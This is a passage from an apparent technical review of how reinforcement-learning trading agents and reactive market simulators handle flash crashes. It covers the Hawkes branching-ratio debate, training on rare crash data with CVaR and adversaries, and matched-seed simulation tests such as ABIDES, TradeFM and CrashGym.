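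A shortcut published the following year makes the problem easy to see. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, estimate the ratio without choosing any shape for φ, using only how much the number of events varies between time windows:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean ÷ variance)

If windows contain an average of 100 price changes with a variance of 100, as they would if the changes were independent and arrived at a constant rate, the estimate is 0. If the variance is 1,600, the estimate is 0.75. The formula closely reproduces Filimonov and Sornette's 2012 results. But anything that makes some windows busier than others raises the variance, whether it is a chain of reactions or a busy news day.

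Each side is right about a flaw in the other's method, since short windows miss slow reactions and long ones count changes in the flow of news as reactions. Later work suggests that the total branching ratio may be the wrong thing to estimate. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, fitted the model to eight heavily traded American shares and found that the total changed by a factor of up to 1.7 depending on how finely the outside rate could vary. Standard statistical criteria favored different versions. The number of events triggered within one second stayed the same, so Lee recommends reporting that instead.

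Even the short-term figure depends on how carefully the data are prepared. American exchanges send their quotes to a central feed with slightly different delays. When a share moves by one cent, the feed often records two price changes less than a millisecond apart, because one exchange's update arrives before another's. Lee found that in most of these shares, about half of the recorded changes were of this kind. Leaving them in made the number of events triggered within one second about three times too high.

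Some researchers still use the model with a ratio near 1. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) accepts that slow changes in outside activity may explain much of the estimate, but keeps the model as a workable description of feedback. By contrast, *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of market data from the E-mini's exchange, treats fits that land exactly at 1 as a sign of changing conditions, a wrongly chosen φ or a numerical problem.

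The possibility most relevant to flash crashes is that a usually stable market briefly becomes unstable. In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, Sornette (2026) simulated event records with a normal ratio of 0.65 and one brief episode at 1.35. Fitting a single ratio to the whole record typically gave 0.96. A single fitted ratio close to 1 could therefore be an average that includes a short episode well above 1, and a firm relying on that average could not tell when the danger occurred.

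Sornette's alternative lets the ratio change during the record and go above 1, and checks whether a burst of outside events would explain the data better. By his formula, the method has an even chance of detecting an episode with a ratio of 1.35 if the episode contains about 60 events, but it needs about 600 events if the ratio is only 1.1. A crash can contain enough events, since the E-mini's price changed up to 194 times in one second on 6 May 2010. Sornette tested the method on simulations and on an outbreak of the disease MERS, so it is still unknown whether the method can distinguish traders' reactions from a rush of outside orders in a real market.

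## Training a policy that holds up outside normal markets

A person who writes a selling rule decides how many shares it sells when the price falls, but a reinforcement-learning trader's response comes from its training data, reward and learning method. Its developer may therefore first see that response during a crash. Machine-learning researchers call a difference between training conditions and the conditions a system meets later "distribution shift". A trader that scores very well in training can still fail after such a shift.

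### How little a crash counts in training

Suppose that one period in 10,000 belongs to a crash. The table shows how many crash periods a training set would contain on average.

| Training data | Periods | Expected crash periods |
|---|---|---|
| Five years of daily share prices | 1,260 | 0.1 |
| Two years of hourly crypto prices | 17,520 | 1.8 |
| One year of one-minute share prices | 98,280 | 9.8 |
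| Five years of one-minute share prices | 491,400 | 49 |

Even 49 crash periods overstate the number of separate crashes, because the periods come in runs. If a crash lasts ten minutes, five years of one-minute prices contain only about five crashes. Adding more assets may not help much. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) used two years of hourly prices for three crypto coins. All three had their worst hour at the same time, on 10 October 2025, when they lost between 15% and 32%, so the data contain one extreme event recorded three times.

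Crashes also have little weight in the average reward. Consider two invented policies. The aggressive one earns $1.00 in each normal period and loses $1,000 in each crash period. The cautious one earns $0.85 and loses $100. With one crash period in 10,000, their average rewards are

aggressive: (9,999 × $1.00 − $1,000) ÷ 10,000 = $0.90

cautious: (9,999 × $0.85 − $100) ÷ 10,000 = $0.84

Training to maximize average reward would select the aggressive policy, because crashes cost it only ten cents per period on average. But ten crash minutes in a row would cost $10,000 and bankrupt a firm with $5,000 of capital. The average doesn't account for the profits a bankrupt firm can no longer earn.

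Many methods also learn from small random batches of past periods. If each batch has 64 periods, fewer than one batch in 150 contains a crash period. The program makes all its other adjustments using batches without any crash periods.

### Prices that ignore the trader's orders

In *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues trained market-making programs on recorded order books for ten European shares from January to August 2010. The period includes 6 May, the day of the American flash crash, but European exchanges had closed before the crash began. The programs' orders could not move the recorded market. The researchers argued that this hardly mattered because the orders were small compared with total trading.

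The programs could hold up to 10,000 shares and could clear their holdings with a market order. In training, such a sale never lowered the price for the next one, so nothing discouraged a program from selling quickly as the price fell. That simplification is reasonable in a normal market but false in a thin one.

Fixed prices also make it easier for a program to memorize its training data. A trading program trained on replayed prices sees the same ones every time, whatever it does, whereas a robot gets varied experience because its movements change what it observes next. *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (2025) identifies this as a major cause of overfitting, in which a program learns the details of its training data instead of a strategy that works on other data.

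### Harm that the reward leaves out

When a market maker withdraws its bids, it avoids a loss, but sellers get worse prices and the market may fall further. A reward based on the market maker's own profit doesn't account for these harms.

In *Robust Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023) gave simulated market makers the option to stop quoting. This increased their profits, made their returns steadier, or both. In some cases the market makers still quoted 99.9% of the time, well above the 90% that the London Stock Exchange requires of registered market makers. That average doesn't show when they were absent. In an 8.5-hour trading day, 0.1% is about 31 seconds, which could cover most of a crash like the one in 2016, when the pound fell almost 9% in 38 seconds.

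A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward for any price fall that the program's own selling causes. But the developer can't tell from recorded prices how large that fall would be, so this requires a simulated market that reacts to the program's orders.

### Guesses in unfamiliar conditions

A learned policy produces an action in every situation, including ones that never occurred in training. Suppose a program learns how many shares to buy after a price fall of a given size, using data in which no fall exceeded 2%. Two formulas might fit those data about equally well.

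| Price fall | 1,000x | 1,000x − 20x³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Buy 1,000 | Buy 980 |
| 2% | Buy 2,000 | Buy 1,840 |
| 10% | Buy 10,000 | Sell 10,000 |

The formulas fit the training data almost equally well, but they lead to opposite actions in a crash. A neural network can learn many more functions than these, and which one it learns can depend on its design and on chance during training. More data from calm markets would not show which function is right for a crash.

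The program may also lack the information to recognize a crash. The market makers in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) observe only the time and their own holdings. Their quotes move with the current price, but the policy cannot distinguish a crash from a calm market if the time and its holdings are the same.

### How far 2010 is a precedent

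Researchers in machine-learning safety often cite the 2010 crash as a failure on rare events. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues write that automated trading systems "unexpectedly overreacted to market aberrations" and created a feedback loop. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) cites the Kirilenko team's study of the E-mini and lists overreacting trading systems as evidence that machine-learning systems are vulnerable.

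The mutual fund's program met conditions very different from those in which such programs normally work, and its own sales helped change those conditions. A learned policy can fail in the same way, but the fund's program did not learn. It followed a written rule, and anyone who read that rule could have seen that it ignored price. The main investigations did not blame a learned policy elsewhere either.

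The 2010 crash is good evidence that automated selling can cause more automated selling, but it is little evidence of how learned policies behave in unfamiliar conditions. A learned policy is harder to check than a program with hand-written rules, because its response to a 10% fall may not be written in a form a person can read. Hendrycks and colleagues propose testing systems in environments that the systems' own actions can change, which would be useful for both kinds of program.

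### Adding crashes to the training data

The simplest remedy is to show the program more crashes. The table shows how this changes the average rewards of the two invented policies.

| Share of crash periods in training | Aggressive | Cautious | Never trades | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (true frequency) | $0.90 | $0.84 | $0 | Aggressive |
| 0.1% | About $0 | $0.75 | $0 | Cautious |
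| 1% | −$9.01 | −$0.16 | $0 | Never trades |

If crashes are made ten times as frequent in training, the result is the cautious policy, which earns 15% less in normal periods. If they are made a hundred times as frequent, the result is a program that doesn't trade at all. A developer can avoid this distortion by showing the program crashes a hundred times as often and counting each one a hundredth as much. The program then trains on crashes regularly, but its objective is unchanged, so training produces the aggressive policy again. Someone therefore still has to decide how much normal profit to give up for protection against crashes.

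A program trained repeatedly on the same few crashes may learn only the details of those crashes. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, recommends generated scenarios because historical crashes are scarce and lack variety. *Diffusion-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Portfolio Optimization under Stress Scenarios* (2025) generates artificial crashes of adjustable severity with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. It reports better results on real data. However, it names 2025 both as a source of crash patterns and as an example of the unexpected conditions the program should handle, so its results for that year may not be a fair test of how the program handles unfamiliar crashes.

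A model that generates artificial market data to make up for a shortage of extreme events can also represent those events poorly. *TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on billions of American share-trading records to produce artificial orders. To save capacity, the model puts every order size above the 99th percentile into a special category, so it can fail to distinguish an order just above the cut-off from one a hundred times larger. The artificial market reproduces several well-known statistical patterns of real returns, including frequent large moves, but a developer who wants to use it to simulate crashes would have to check separately that the crashes are realistic.

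### Penalizing the worst outcomes

Another approach changes the training objective to minimizing conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which is the average loss in the worst cases. At the 99.9% level, those are the worst 0.1% of outcomes. In the invented example, they are ten periods out of 10,000, one crash and nine normal ones. The aggressive policy's CVaR is ($1,000 − 9 × $1.00) ÷ 10, or $99.10, and the cautious policy's is $9.24. Minimizing CVaR would therefore lead to the cautious policy over the aggressive one, but a program that never trades would do better still, with a CVaR of zero, so developers of ordinary trading programs need to combine CVaR with average profit.

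CVaR is hard to estimate because so few outcomes count. Out of 50,000 simulated outcomes, only 50 are in the worst 0.1%. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, also use less extreme losses. They fit a standard curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to all losses above a threshold u and extend it into the tail:

CVaR ≈ u + σ ÷ (1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1) ÷ ξ]

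Here σ is the scale of the losses above u, and ξ describes how slowly very large losses become rarer. The ratio s is the share of losses above u divided by the share in the tail of interest. If u is $10, 5% of losses exceed it, σ is $4 and ξ is 0.25, then s is 50 and the CVaR at the 99.9% level is about $51. The fit uses 2,500 of the 50,000 outcomes, but the estimate assumes that the curve stays accurate far into the tail.

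Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested this on a simulated trader who has sold an option and buys or sells the underlying asset to offset the risk. The asset's price occasionally jumps, usually upwards, which can make the option very expensive for its seller. They trained one policy with the direct CVaR estimate and another with the fitted curve. Then they tested both on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1%, counting gains as negative losses.

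| Trader's loss | Ordinary paths, direct estimate | Ordinary paths, fitted curve | Extreme paths, direct estimate | Extreme paths, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The policies perform almost identically on ordinary paths, where the fitted curve costs the typical trader about 0.23. On extreme paths, the fitted curve reduces the average loss by 43%. A test on 100,000 ordinary paths was therefore not enough to reveal a large difference in crash performance. The advantage persisted with 50,000 to 400,000 training paths. But the extreme paths came from the same price model as the training paths, so the test covers only rare events that this model can produce.

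The simulated price also ignored the trader's orders, which can make tail penalties dangerous when many traders use them. On recorded prices, a program can achieve a low CVaR by selling everything after the first 1% fall, because it gets out before the rest of the crash. In a real market, the rule has a high feedback gain, and the penalty meant to make the program safer would have taught it to sell into a crash.

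*Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) combines CVaR training and extra sampling of bad outcomes with a separate layer that restricts the policy's trades. Such a layer can limit how fast a policy trades even if the policy learned during training to sell too much.

### Penalties on holdings

Developers often penalize market makers for large holdings. Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues instead reduced the reward for profits on shares the program was holding:

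reward = profit − the larger of 0 and η × holdings × price change

If the program holds 1,000 shares and the price rises ten cents, it makes $100. With η at 0.6, only $40 of that gain counts. If the price falls ten cents, the whole $100 loss counts. This makes betting on price rises less rewarding relative to earning the gap between bid and ask.

For HSBC shares, this changed an average daily loss of 12 units into a profit of 14, where a unit is 10,000 times the average gap between bid and ask. The standard deviation of daily results fell from 155 to 11. For Santander, the average profit fell from 40 to 6 and the standard deviation from 256 to 13. The drop in Santander's profit may not be a real decline, because with such large daily swings, an average of 40 over a 40-day test could easily be luck.

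*Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds that rewards based only on profit can produce unstable market makers. It notes that a fixed penalty doesn't adapt when volatility changes. A penalty tuned in calm markets may be too weak in a crash. But a penalty that rises sharply with volatility would encourage many market makers to sell their holdings at the same time.

### Training against an adversary

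Spooner and Savani replaced fixed market conditions with an opponent that learns to make the market maker lose money. The opponent controls the price trend, how often orders arrive, and how quickly the chance of a trade declines as the market maker quotes further from the current price. The market maker has to find quotes that work even when these conditions are unfavorable.

The next table shows how much different kinds of training reduce performance in normal conditions. Every program was tested in the same fixed market without an opponent.

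| Training | Average profit | Standard deviation | Gap between its bid and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conditions | 67.0 | 12.0 | 1.42 |
| Random conditions | 66.7 | 11.8 | 1.36 |
| Fixed conditions, small penalty on holdings | 66.1 | 7.4 | 1.44 |
| Fixed conditions, penalty ten times as large | 63.4 | 6.8 | 1.60 |
| Adversary controlling all three settings | 65.1 | 6.7 | 1.44 |

Training against the adversary reduced average profit by about 3% and the standard deviation by 44%. Training under random conditions helped very little. The small penalty on holdings provided most of the same benefit and reduced profit by about 1%, so the adversary's main advantage in this test was that nobody had to choose the size of a penalty. Spooner and Savani report that programs trained against an adversary controlling the trend also did better when test conditions were random or hostile.

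Training against an adversary made market makers steadier only when the adversary controlled the price trend. When it could only make trades less likely, they were no steadier than after ordinary training. This is a serious gap because disappearing buyers are a large part of the problem in flash crashes. The adversary could also push a $100 price by at most $5 over a whole trading episode, and volatility never changed, so training did not include a 9% fall within a minute.

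*Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) combines an adversary with a model that generates market data. The combination could expose a trading program to more varied conditions than three adjustable settings would, but the generator still has to produce believable crashes.

### Recent tests in unfamiliar markets

*Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) tests market-making programs in a simulated market where buying or selling dominates for a while before conditions change. As these one-sided periods grew longer, one program's average profit fell until it became a loss. Another program stayed profitable on average in every test outside its training conditions, but its bad outcomes got worse. A positive average profit is therefore weak evidence that a firm could survive the worst cases.

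*Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) compares market makers' results in 2019, a calm year, and 2020, when the COVID-19 crisis began. In one result for 2020, robust training raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, from 1.87 to between 4.55 and 5.52. The improvements were largest and most consistent for highly liquid assets, which are easy to trade without moving the price much. This is encouraging evidence for turbulent markets that still have buyers, but much weaker evidence for a flash crash, when even a normally liquid asset can lose most of its depth.

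### Three agents trained on crypto prices

Aldridge and colleagues used different rewards to train three kinds of agent on hourly prices of the coins AAVE, Ethereum Classic and SUI. This is the study behind Aldridge's model of herding, and its agents had the same three levels of investment: full, half or none. They could move by one level each hour. Its basic reward was

reward = (position × next return − trading cost) ÷ recent volatility − crash penalty × position

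where the crash penalty applied only when the market was crashing. The "rational arbitrageur" faced extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading. The "manipulator" received a bonus for frequent trading and cared mostly about the near future. The "herd-follower" received a bonus for being invested when prices had risen and out when they had fallen.

Aldridge shows mathematically how strongly such a bonus can control an agent's behaviour. Suppose a half-invested agent looks only one hour ahead, expects a 0.1% return against the trend, pays 0.1% in trading costs, and faces 1% volatility. Any bonus larger than 0.2 plus the crash penalty makes it follow the trend anyway.

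Aldridge and colleagues trained each kind of agent with two methods, one of them Q-learning with a neural network. They counted the hours in which an agent lost more than 2% and estimated which inputs affected its decisions most.

| Agent | Frequency of large losses | Length of losing episodes | Most influential inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herd-follower | Highest | Shortest | Price trends over 24 and 4 hours, time of day |
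| Rational arbitrageur | Moderate | Limited | Fall from the week's high, other coins' returns, time of day |
| Manipulator | Lowest | Longest | Recent volatility, time of day, own position |

These rankings are tentative. The researchers judged episode lengths by eye from charts covering about 1,750 hours per coin. The paper reports results from a single training run per agent, although its methods section mentions five. With one of the two methods, the rational agent stopped trading altogether on two of the three coins, which the researchers treat as a training failure.

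Where it traded, the rational agent had the steadiest risk-adjusted returns. But each agent traded alone at recorded prices, so the results don't show how its orders would affect a market. The herd-follower's brief losses are misleading for the same reason, because in Aldridge's model its selling prolongs the market's falls.

The rational agent's steady returns may come from behaviour that would make a crash worse. It tends to reduce its position as the price falls, and the crash penalty gives all three agents a reason to sell during a crash. Suppose an agent with $1 million invested sells everything gradually over a 10% fall, or $100,000 for each 1%. If each $1 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, every 1% fall leads the agent to push the price down another 0.1%, a feedback gain of 0.1. Ten agents with the same policy would have a combined gain of 1, so each 1% fall would cause another.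 In a test on recorded prices, each agent would still show the same steady returns as one trading alone.

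## Testing one system in a simulated market that reacts

A test can reveal the harm those ten agents could do only if its market responds to their sales. A reactive simulator creates such a market by using simulated traders instead of recorded prices. The tester can run the same market with and without the system and compare how far the price falls.

### What a replay test leaves out

The simplest replay tests fill every order at the recorded price. More careful ones rebuild the order book from recorded orders, so a large sale uses up bids and temporarily lowers the price. In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) placed large orders in this kind of replay and in a reactive market. In the replay, they sold twice the quantity bid for at the best price. The price dropped, then returned to its recorded path, because the recorded orders that followed were unaffected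 by the sale. In the reactive market, a sale that took every bid within 1% of the best one moved the price to a new level, where it stayed. The two price moves aren't directly comparable because the orders differed in size, but only in the reactive market could simulated traders change their behaviour in response.

A replay of recorded market data can show the first price fall that the tested system causes, but not how other traders' reactions would amplify it. Suppose a share's lowest recorded price was $99.10, so another firm's stop-loss order at $99.00 never triggered. In the replay, the tested system's sales push the price to $98.90. In a real market, this fall would trigger the stop-loss, adding to the selling, and some market makers might cancel their bids. The replay leaves out the stop-loss sale and keeps supplying the bids that arrived on the day.

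### Building the market and checking it

The tester first fills the market with background traders. Balch and colleagues used 100 "zero-intelligence" traders, which randomly decide to buy or sell at prices based on a rough estimate of the share's value. These traders keep the order book supplied with orders, but none of them withdraws in a panic or owes money to a lender. A test for flash crashes also needs market makers that cut back their quotes under stress, investors trading with borrowed money, and stop-loss orders.

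*Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data* (2022) distinguishes two properties to check in a simulated market, realism and responsiveness. A realistic market reproduces statistical features of real prices, called stylized facts. For example, extreme returns are more common than a bell curve predicts, and turbulent periods cluster together. *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* (2023) treats reproducing four of the 11 features on a standard list as acceptable and six as desirable, partly because some are hard to detect even in real data.

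Passing this check is weak evidence about crashes. In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018), simulated returns had heavy tails whether or not a flash crash occurred, although crashes made the tails much heavier.

To check how the simulated market responds, the tester sends a burst of buy or sell orders and sees whether the price moves by a realistic amount. For a crash test, the tester should compare the response with order books recorded under stress. The tester should also check how much depth disappears after the burst and how quickly it returns.

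### Running the market twice

The tester next adds a program that sells a large quantity, and runs the market once with the tested system and once without it. If the program sells a fixed number of shares per minute, the outside shock is the same in both runs. It is also useful to test with a program that follows trading volume, as the mutual fund's did in 2010. This adds a feedback loop, because the tested system's trades can speed up the program's selling.

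Both runs should use the same random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random numbers. Each simulated trader should also have its own sequence of random numbers, as in *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019). If all traders shared one sequence, a single extra draw by the tested system would change every number drawn after it. With separate sequences, any difference between the two runs comes from the tested system and the reactions to it.

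The tester must also decide what "without the system" means. If the system only sells, the tester can remove it or stop it from sending orders. Removing a market maker also removes its bids, so the comparison might show that it makes the fall smaller. That result is fair if no other firm would take its place. If another firm would, the second run should include an ordinary market maker of the same size.

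The tester then calculates the amplification factor for each seed from the two falls. The following table shows invented results for a system that holds 50,000 shares in a market with a fifth of its normal depth.

| Seed | Deepest fall without the system | Deepest fall with the system | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.06 |
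| 4 | 2.4% | 2.9% | 1.21 |
| 5 | 1.9% | 2.1% | 1.11 |
| 6 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.10 |
| 7 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.06 |
| 8 | 2.5% | 8.5% | 3.40 |

The median factor is 1.10, so the system typically makes the fall about 10% deeper. Comparing runs with different seeds could easily hide this effect. For example, the fall with the system at seed 3 is smaller than the fall without it at seed 4.

At seed 8, the price stops falling at 2.5% without the system. With the system, the price falls past 3%, where many simulated investors have placed stop-losses, and the market crashes. The average factor across all eight seeds is 1.39, which reflects neither the small effect in a typical run nor the size of the one crash. The tester should therefore report the median, the worst result, and how many runs exceed a limit chosen before the test.

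Eight seeds are far too few to estimate how often such a crash would happen. One bad run in eight is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to just over 50%. If the tester ran 300 seeds without a bad result, the rate would probably be below 1% in that simulated market.

The tester can confirm the cause by rerunning seed 8 without the stop-losses. If the factor drops to about 1.1, the danger comes from the system and the stop-losses together. After changing the system, the tester should use new seeds, since a change that fixes seed 8 might not help with others.

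The report should give the size and duration of each fall as well as the factor. A system that deepens a fall from 0.1% to 0.3% has a factor of 3 but does little harm. The factor also doesn't distinguish a 5% fall lasting two seconds from one lasting ten minutes.

### Which kind of simulator to use

Simulators with hand-written traders are best for finding out why a price fall grew. ABIDES can run tens of thousands of traders and record what each one does. It models its exchange messages on Nasdaq's and gives each pair of participants its own network delay. Testers can also set how long each trader takes to compute a decision. This matters for a language model that needs ten seconds to answer, because the market has changed by the time its order arrives. A test that paused the market while the model was computing would miss the effect of this delay.

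Early simulations of this kind tried to recreate flash crashes. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* modeled its seller on the one behind the large sale of 6 May 2010. Bids almost vanished just before the simulated price crashed, and the price then recovered. But the simulation did not reproduce the long period of volatility that followed the real crash, because its random traders had no lasting response to the crash. In *Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal and Napoletano, 2014), high-frequency traders helped to cause flash crashes by widening the gap between bid and ask and by selling at the same time as one another. When they cancelled orders more often, crashes became more frequent but shorter.

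Training a reinforcement-learning policy takes far more trials than testing one, so the simulator's speed matters more. Lu and colleagues cite JAX-LOB, which runs many order books in parallel on graphics processors. A policy trained in a simulated market may learn to exploit its quirks, so the final test should use a different simulator.

Generative models learn order flow from data, so the tester doesn't have to write rules for each trader. TradeFM predicts the next order or cancellation, a matching program executes it, and the model receives the updated market before predicting again. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues trained it on data from 2024 and tested it on data from January to September 2025. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real ten-second returns was 0.013 for TradeFM and 0.039 for a simulator based on a Hawkes process, the aftershock model described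 earlier.

Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues also tried a simple stress test on one sample asset, injecting sell orders at ten times their normal frequency. The average price over ten runs fell, as it should, but the direction of a price move is much easier to get right than its size. TradeFM also groups extreme price levels together, as it does the largest orders. Once the price has fallen far enough since the opening, further falls don't change the model's price-level input. TradeFM is therefore better suited to creating varied background trading than to measuring a deep crash. The researchers say they still need to validate it for stress testing.

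### CrashGym

Lu and colleagues built CrashGym to test whether experiments in a simulated market help language models make better decisions. The models act much like a regulator who expects a crash and has to choose between two ways of limiting it, and they do not trade themselves.

Each episode has 96 steps. At step 1, a leveraged trader, which uses borrowed money, buys 160 to 240 lots. The model's chosen measure takes effect at step 4. At step 8, an outside account sells 160 to 240 lots, and the market maker cuts its bids and offers from 400 lots at each price to between 24 and 56. No news about the asset's value arrives, so any fall in price comes from trading.

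Three mechanisms can turn this burst of selling into a crash. The first is a lasting price impact. The market maker lowers the center of its quotes by

40 × lots sold ÷ initial depth of the ten best bids

If it initially bids for 40 lots at each price, a sale of 160 lots lowers the center by 40 × 160 ÷ 400, or 16 ticks. The sale itself fills only the bids at the four best prices.

The market maker also withdraws depth as the price falls, following the formula given earlier. The leveraged trader is the forced seller described earlier, and each of its sales can increase its margin shortfall. Every CrashGym market has lasting impact, but some have both of the other two mechanisms, some have either one alone, and some have neither.

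The model chooses either to make the leveraged trader sell half its holding before the shock or to keep a bid for 40 lots at the best price throughout. In some conditions, it can first run up to eight experiments in a laboratory copy of the market. CrashGym then tries both choices in the target market, which has the same settings but different random seeds. Each choice's score is the sum of how far the price is below its pre-shock level at every step, plus trading costs. Regret is the difference in score between the model's choice and the better one.

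The main study used 24 new markets, with two decisions per market in each condition. The table gives the results for Luna, a variant of ChatGPT 5.6.4.

| Information available to Luna | Average regret | Better choice, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Description and a summary of trading without a shock | 8.9 | 30 |
| The same, plus experiment results from an unrelated market | 6.5 | 33 |
| Experiments in a market where one trader's mix of strategies evolves | 3.8 | 37 |
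| Experiments in a market where that mix stays fixed | 2.7 | 44 |

Experiments in the evolving market reduced Luna's regret by 5.1 units, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 9.5. But results from an unrelated market also seemed to help, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so Luna may have benefited partly from general information about crashes. Two other variants, Sol and Terra, left so many decisions incomplete that their main comparisons are unresolved.

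The gain is also small in market terms. Under the scoring formula, one unit is equivalent to the price being half a tick lower for one step, so the average saving of 5.1 units is equivalent to half a tick, or 0.005% of the starting price, for about five steps.

CrashGym's design is more useful for testing a trading system than Luna's results. Researchers can enable the crash mechanisms in stages to see which one makes a difference. The evolving strategies brought no clear benefit over fixed ones, so extra detail in a simulator doesn't necessarily improve the decision. A tester would still have to change the market maker for the worst scenarios, because it always keeps at least a quarter of its depth and never widens its quotes. During the 2016 sterling crash, by contrast, some platforms ran out of bids.

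### A simulated Bitcoin crash

Pham and colleagues based their simulator on 66 sharp falls in Bitcoin futures they had identified between 2020 and 2024. They gave Mistral-7B, a small language model, data on each phase of these falls and asked it how four types of trader would behave. They used its answers to set the ranges for features such as order size and how readily a trader cancels orders. 100 simulated traders then followed these settings in 500 runs, without further input from the language model.

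A run counted as a crash if the price fell by at least 1.93% within one second. The researchers compared the language model's settings with broad random ones and with values from earlier studies.

| | Language model's settings | Random settings | Earlier studies' settings | Real data or target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a crash | 17.6% | 0.8% | 15.2% | 5% to 40% |
| Excess kurtosis (how common extreme returns are) | 29 | 26 | 77 | 8,582 |
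| Net order flow during the fall | −5.0 | −2.9 | −2.9 | −2.7 |

The language model's settings produced many more crashes than the random ones, but only slightly more than the settings from earlier studies. The model's settings reached the target with almost twice the net selling of real crashes, so the crash rate may be realistic for the wrong reason. Extreme returns were also far too rare in the simulation, partly because the real figure covers only periods around crashes, while the simulated one covers every run. Pham and colleagues also blame the lack of herding among the traders and their price rule, in which the price moves in proportion to net orders.

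Pham and colleagues then estimated the crash rate if either leverage or one-sided trading were one standard deviation lower before a crash. The predicted rate fell to 13.6% with lower leverage and to 17.4% with less one-sided trading. But they got these figures from a regression on the completed runs and did not rerun the market with less borrowing. They also calculated leverage from the speed and acceleration of the price, which doesn't directly measure borrowing. The result is weak evidence that limiting leverage would prevent crashes, even in the simulator. They make no causal claim about real Bitcoin markets.

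### Realistic prices for the wrong reasons

The main objection to reactive tests is that very different simulated markets can produce equally realistic prices. Platt and Gebbie (2016), in *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?*, fitted six settings of a simulator to a week of prices for one South African share 20 times, starting from random points. The attempts ended with different settings that matched the data about equally well.

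Platt and Gebbie had earlier found a more serious problem in the model that Jacob Leal and Napoletano used to link high-frequency trading with flash crashes. They could not determine the setting for the number of high-frequency traders from price data, and researchers would need to vary that setting to study the link. They had more success with settings for the mechanics of the order book than with those for traders' behaviour. They accept that the fitting method might be partly responsible. But if price data cannot determine the number of high-frequency traders, two simulators could match calm prices equally well and still give different results for the same trading system, with an amplification factor of 1.1 in one and 3 in the other.

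Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, shows how much can depend on a single assumption. In his simulated market, background traders place their orders around a reference price:

reference price = φ × fundamental value + (1 − φ) × current price

After a fall in price, new bids still arrive near the asset's value if φ is 1, but follow the price down if φ is 0. The price recovered from a large injected sale when φ was 1. When φ was 0 and investors held positions worth eight times their own money, the market collapsed without any injected sale, and one side of the order book was empty 66% of the time.

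Novotny also ran matched markets with and without leverage, much as a tester would run them with and without a trading system. In a market with some trend-following, leverage increased the share of time that one side of the order book was empty by 7 percentage points when φ was 0.20 and by 35 points when φ was 0.10. It had no such effect when φ was 1. A tester who assumed that buyers always return to fundamental value could therefore approve a system that would be dangerous when they don't.

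Testing in several simulators helps only if their assumptions differ. Two simulators in which bids always return to the asset's value could give the same wrong result. Varying the assumptions within one simulator is often more informative, because the tester can find the point at which the system fails and ask whether a real market could reach it.

Sometimes there is outside evidence on that question. In Novotny's model, the fall that a leveraged investor can absorb before a forced sale is

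(1 ÷ leverage − required margin) ÷ (1 − required margin)

At eight times leverage, this is 7.9% with a required margin of 5%, but only 2.8% with a required margin of 10%. A tester can look up an exchange's margin rules. It is much harder to know how closely buyers will follow a falling price, so the test should cover a wide range of values for φ.

The strongest test of a simulator is whether it can predict an event that wasn't used to build it. TradeFM was tested this way on 2025 data, but only for ordinary trading statistics, not for a crash. Pham and colleagues built and judged their simulator on the same 66 events. Their data end in December 2024, so they could use the October 2025 crash as a new test. They could keep the simulator's settings fixed, enter the market's condition just before the crash and the size of the first wave of selling, and predict how depth, forced sales and prices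 would develop. A flawed simulator is less likely to match all three than to match the price alone.

Even a successful prediction would leave some doubt about a new trading system, because the system was not in the market during the past crash. The prediction would support the simulator's model of how other traders react to selling, but the new system's own effect would still be an extrapolation. That extrapolation becomes less reliable as the system's orders get larger relative to those in the recorded crash.

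## Testing many AI agents in one market

A trading system that barely moves the price when tested alone can still help cause a crash if hundreds of other accounts run similar systems. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 put many AI agents into one simulated market, and their results differ on how likely the agents are to act together.

### Why systems that pass alone can fail together

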